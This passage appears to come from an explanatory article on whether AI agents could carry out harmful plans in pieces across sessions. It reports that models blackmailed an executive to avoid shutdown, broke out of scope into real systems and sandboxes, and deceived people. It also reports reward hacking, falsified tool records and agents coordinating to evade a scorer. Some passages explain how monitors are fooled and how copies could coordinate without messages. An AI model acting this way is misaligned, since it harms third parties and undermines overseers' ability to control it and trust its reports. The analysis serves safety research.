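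Banks must also file suspicious-activity reports, which depend more on judgement than on a fixed limit. In general, a bank must file one if transactions total at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds, are designed to evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. Several deposits just below $10,000 on successive days could therefore lead to a report even though no daily total was large enough to require one by itself.

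Banks usually file these reports after the transaction. A bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the facts that prompt the report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and the duty to report does not by itself require it to stop the transaction. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, where investigators can search records from many banks together. They can connect deposits that no single bank could, but often only after the money has moved.

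Banks and other financial firms file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year. The system therefore produces many leads, but the number of reports doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many structured deposits went unreported. It doesn't measure the false-positive rate either, since a report records a suspicion rather than a proven offence.

### Why banks have an easier task

A bank has to verify its customers' identities when they open accounts, so it can usually add up each customer's deposits. People can still use someone else's name or several banks, but this takes more effort than opening another free account with an AI service. Anthropic says it can now require users to verify their identity after signs of abuse, and that it bans the accounts of users who don't.

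A firm that runs its own agent already controls the agent's accounts, but it can't add up the agent's actions the way a bank adds up cash deposits. A bank can total two $9,000 deposits to $18,000 without knowing what the customer intended, but there is no equivalent total for reading a deal file and emailing a partner.

### Splits that nobody reports

The published cases cannot show what share of splitting goes undetected, because a threat report includes a case only if the company noticed it and chose to publish it. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

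This selection can make people who split up harmful work look more careless than they are. Suppose 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones do this, and a provider detects 60 of the careless groups but only 5 of the careful ones. About 92% of the known cases will be careless, although half of all the groups were careful. Someone who tuned a monitor on those 65 cases would learn mostly about people who repeat themselves, send requests very quickly or write down what they are doing.

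The reports also contain little information about harmless activity that resembles an attack. One exception is a 30-day search in which Anthropic looked for biological research linked to hostile states' institutions. Even with that narrow focus, most of the roughly 35 separate research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. Experts had to read the work to tell which was legitimate.

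## Whether models form such intentions and can coordinate across sessions

In the published cases, people supplied the plan and a model carried out pieces of it. A scheming model would have to form a harmful aim on its own, keep that aim from one step to the next, plan over many steps, hide the plan, and coordinate across sessions if one session isn't enough.

The office leak takes two tool calls in one session, so the model would need an aim and some discretion but hardly any planning. Weakening a firm's software over ten sessions would need all four. The ability to plan is the least doubtful of them, since in 2025 Claude assigned parts of the espionage group's attacks to other copies of itself.

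A model could have the same aim in every session without remembering earlier ones, because every session runs on the same weights, the numbers that training produced. If training left an aim in the weights, each session would start with that aim even if its context were empty. A new session would lack only a record of how far the plan had got.

### Break-ins without a hidden aim

Anthropic stated in 2026 that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. This is some evidence that they don't, because the company checks every model it releases and has more records of them than anyone else. But it would have made the same statement if a model had hidden its goals well enough.

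Several incidents later in 2026 gave investigators more evidence. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was asked to retrieve secret data from a target machine and was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. In each run, a single copy of the model worked for 10 to 34 hours.

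In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and then got into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic tested whether this belief explained the model's behaviour by restarting the models from points in the record and changing the evidence they saw. It also checked how many of the models' actions auto mode would have denied.

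| Model | What it concluded | What it did in the reruns | Actions auto mode would have denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real | Carried on when the evidence was clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous | 66% |
| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica, until it noticed its mistake and stopped | Kept attacking in most reruns | 7% |
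| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when it had signs that nobody had authorised the attack | 55% |

*The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.*

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight or conceal evidence. In July, Anthropic said the models had carried out the attacks because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September because the explanation relied too much on the models' statements about their beliefs.

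Mythos 5 pursued the task it had been given and took actions that an ordinary check would mostly have denied. A scheming model that used only permitted actions would do almost the opposite. The incidents are therefore poor evidence for hidden aims, but they do show that a model can do serious harm for hours without having a hidden aim. Anthropic's later questioning of Mythos 5 does bear on concealment, because the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would read its answers.

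Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. It first filtered for transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. This was a sensible way to look for more break-ins, but it could not have found a leak like the one in the office, where sending email is part of the job.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with the same model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. The model deceived a person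 over several steps, but it was still working on its assigned challenge. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training improved them or they recognised that they were being tested.

### Giving a model a motive

Evaluators can give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave and count how often it does, without waiting for incidents.

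In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had 16 models act as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself, and they reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

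In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used a broader set of 26 evaluations to count covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that the user needs. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before training meant to prevent them, and in 0.4% after. Part of that drop may come from models noticing the test, since the researchers also found that models act covertly less often when they think they are being evaluated.

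In 2026 Anthropic built simulations based on that summer's incidents. One was a hacking challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another gave the model coding tasks it could not finish without probing the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. A third was a simplified version of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

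| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking challenge | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 35% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant with extra training towards reward hacking | – | – | 38% |

*Share of simulated runs. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. A dash means that Anthropic gives no figure in its text or charts.*

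The last row suggests that an unwanted aim could come from training for a different behavior. Anthropic trained the variant to be more willing to cheat for a high score, and it carried out a whole chain of attacks in more than a third of runs, though nobody had trained it to attack Hugging Face. Given the sampling uncertainty, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

A standing objection to all such tests is that an artificial setting may prompt the behaviour. A model that finds a compromising email minutes before its shutdown may just be continuing the story that the scene suggests. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with early research on language in apes, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals. Summerfield and colleagues ask for proper control conditions and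 clearer hypotheses.

The objection is serious, but recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. In Anthropic's 2026 simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A test can therefore overstate the harm a model would do in a real workplace if the model treats the scene as a game, or understate it if the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. The rates are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and do not measure the chance that a deployed agent has a hidden aim.

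None of these tests gives the model a goal it could achieve with permitted actions alone. Blackmail and sandbox escapes are plainly forbidden, so they are easy to score. A test of the office leak would have to establish why the deal terms were in the email, since a careless summary could produce the same text.

### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

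The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR analysed 44 incidents and found that agents cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment (agents running without the company's permission), but could not have made it robust.

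Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic's current models were trained, and tests of those models. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and judges the expected harm from it to be low. It cautions, among other things, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-specific misalignment may be harder to find than expected. The second caution matters for the office, where a model might behave well except when working on takeover files.

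*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

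METR's reasoning is less reassuring for small harms than for large ones, because limited capabilities may well stop a model from causing a catastrophe but would not stop it from reading a file and writing an email. Capabilities are also improving quickly, so a conclusion based on their limits needs regular review. The absence of observed scheming still lowers the probability that an agent in use today has a hidden aim, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how often the methods would find one.

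### Why written reasoning could reveal the plan

Monitoring a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, could help most where checks on actions are weakest. If the office agent writes that the partner would benefit from knowing the price and that a scheduling email is a good place to mention it, a monitor reading this could see the motive before the email goes out.

A complicated plan should be easier to detect in a model's written reasoning than a simple one, because the model has more to work out. To weaken a program over ten sessions, a model would have to keep track of what it had already changed and what to change next. Adding one sentence to an email takes so little thought that the model might write nothing about it.

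Reasoning can also stop being informative even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026), Yan and Hewitt studied what happens when training rewards the wrong thing. They used three open-weight models and three tasks: writing within a word limit, judging which of two answers is better, and solving programming problems. For each task, they trained one copy of a model on a correct reward and another on a faulty one. The faulty rewards favoured answers that exceeded the word limit, answers from Google's Gemini, and programs that passed some tests but failed others.

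Models trained with the faulty rewards gave the wrongly rewarded kind of answer 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the correctly trained copies. A monitor read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the bad answers. On the first task, models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On the programming task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained signs that the model was not pursuing the stated task.

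In Yan and Hewitt's remedy, a language model compares high-reward and low-reward answers from the training records and describes what the reward seems to favour. The researchers then retrain the original model with this description in half of the prompts, so that it learns to mention the real objective in its reasoning even when the description is absent. The monitor's recall rose to 85%, but the models still gave bad answers 79% of the time. The training also caused more false alarms on correctly trained models, especially in the judging task.

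These models had learned a habit that needed no reasoning, rather than forming a secret plan. The result shows that a model can act against its instructions while its chain of thought discusses only following them, so a clean chain of thought doesn't prove that the model complied. The result is weaker evidence about plans that take many steps, because the model may have to write down its progress. Nobody has shown how far the 18% would carry over to such plans.

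A monitor can also give too much weight to a model's reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, which review records after the event, on the break-ins. In the Mythos 5 case, it flagged only about 1% of actions because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half. In the internal research model's case, the reasoning helped. The monitor caught that case largely because the model had written about the harm, and would probably have missed it otherwise.

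Both results come from single incidents, but they suggest having the monitor judge a session twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and counting an alarm from either reading. This would produce more false alarms.

### Agents that found each other

OpenAI's agents provided the clearest example of coordination in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one turned part of the store into a message board.

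About 1,200 agents used the board over the following days. They were trying to get a passing score, and they worked on the false assumption that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution that looked like cheating. Much of their joint work went into getting past this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of their search for clues about how the scorer worked.

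The agents divided up the work. During its active periods, one coordinator sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a task that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run an experiment for the others, which produced information that no agent could have obtained alone. The agents also got in each other's way, sometimes came into conflict, and never found the general cheat they were looking for.

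This comes closer to the threat than any simulation. The agents kept an objective for days, planned over many steps, coordinated and tried to deceive. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls, though the investigators found only small and obvious tests.

The attack still differs from scheming in the office. Its objective arose from the assigned exercise, and the main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The attack was also a real break-in rather than a series of permitted steps. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the *Brief independent investigation*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also discussed their cheating freely in their reasoning, so the investigators could tell what they were trying to do.

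Perhaps most worrying, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, and a researcher told them that the models had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. An agent can therefore pick up a harmful aim during deployment. PulseAugur's *AI risk reports must account for deployment-time misalignment spread* summarises an argument that the spread of such aims could matter more in the near term than aims formed in training.

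### Notes, and copies that never communicate

The agents on the board could ask each other questions and get answers. Sessions that never overlap can still pass on a plan through a stored note, and this happened in the July incident too. The agent that started the board later gave its research to a newcomer with the same exercise and a larger budget. The newcomer began with an empty memory, but it did not have to restart the project, and it became the main coordinator.

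In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, the model could find a board where other agents had left directions for the attack. None of the eight production models tested carried it out in any run, compared with 38% for the variant with extra training towards reward hacking. The simulation may have been unconvincing, and it contained a few prepared notes instead of hundreds of active agents. But the results suggest that a model's training has a large effect on whether it joins such an attack.

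Copies of a model could also act together without any message or note. They have the same weights, so in similar situations they will tend to make similar choices. Suppose a deal file contains ten facts, and every copy that reads it is inclined to slip one of them into an email to the partner. With a shared list of what has already gone out, ten sessions would be enough. If each copy picks a fact at random instead, the expected number of sessions before all ten have gone out is

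10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.

The lack of communication makes the plan slower and more repetitive but doesn't prevent it. It would hinder tasks in which one step depends on another far more, because a copy of the model could not tell whether the earlier step had happened.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic measured this kind of coordination in their investigations. The July incident offers only a hint of it. Agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, so more than one of them had come up with the same idea. But they also had the same tool and faced the same obstacle, which may be enough to explain why.

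### A monitor built from the same model

A firm may use the same model as both agent and monitor. If the model had a hidden aim, the monitor might share it and let the agent's actions pass.

Wijk and colleagues faced this problem in their investigation. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so they relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. They found no specific instance of the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed one.

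A monitor may be lenient because it is colluding with the agent, because it has the same blind spots, or because it has read so much of the agent's reasoning that it has come to agree with it. Anthropic's work on the Mythos 5 incident supports the third explanation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown single tool results without the rest of the session were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the copy that had been attacking it for hours.

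Withholding the agent's reasoning from the monitor helps against persuasion. A monitor from another developer is less likely to share the agent's hidden aim and may have different blind spots, though models trained on similar text could share many of them. People can also read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor passed. Planting sessions known to be harmful measures the monitor's ordinary mistakes well, but a colluding monitor might recognise a planted session and report it to look reliable. A monitor could plausibly side with a copy of itself, but neither investigation measured how often this happens.

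### A scheming model and a person who splits a task

A model would have some advantages over the people in the published cases. It already has the firm's permissions, so it needs no false accounts, and it has nobody to report to.

| | Person who splits a task | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | Well documented in many cases | Not observed in ordinary use, according to Anthropic in 2026 |
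| Memory between sessions | Their own memory and notes | Only what it can store in the firm's systems |
| Access | Has to obtain accounts and mislead the model | Already has the permissions it needs for its job |
| Helpers | Has to recruit people or direct agents | Copies that may share its aim, or may refuse |
| Private thought | Complete | Partial, since monitors can read its written reasoning |
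| Knowledge of the monitor | Can probe it through many accounts | Depends on its training and on what it finds at work |
| After detection | Can return under another name | The firm can withdraw every copy |

*What each would have and lack.*

Investigators can repeat a situation exactly to test whether a model acted deliberately, which they can't do with a human suspect. A firm that found deal terms in an agent's scheduling email could restore the session to the moment before the agent wrote it and run it a hundred times. It could then change one fact, such as whether the partner stands to gain from the terms, and run it a hundred more times. If the terms appeared in 30 emails in the first set and none in the second, carelessness would be a poor explanation. The firm would need a full record of the session, and a model that identified the runs as a possible test might leave the terms out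 of both sets.
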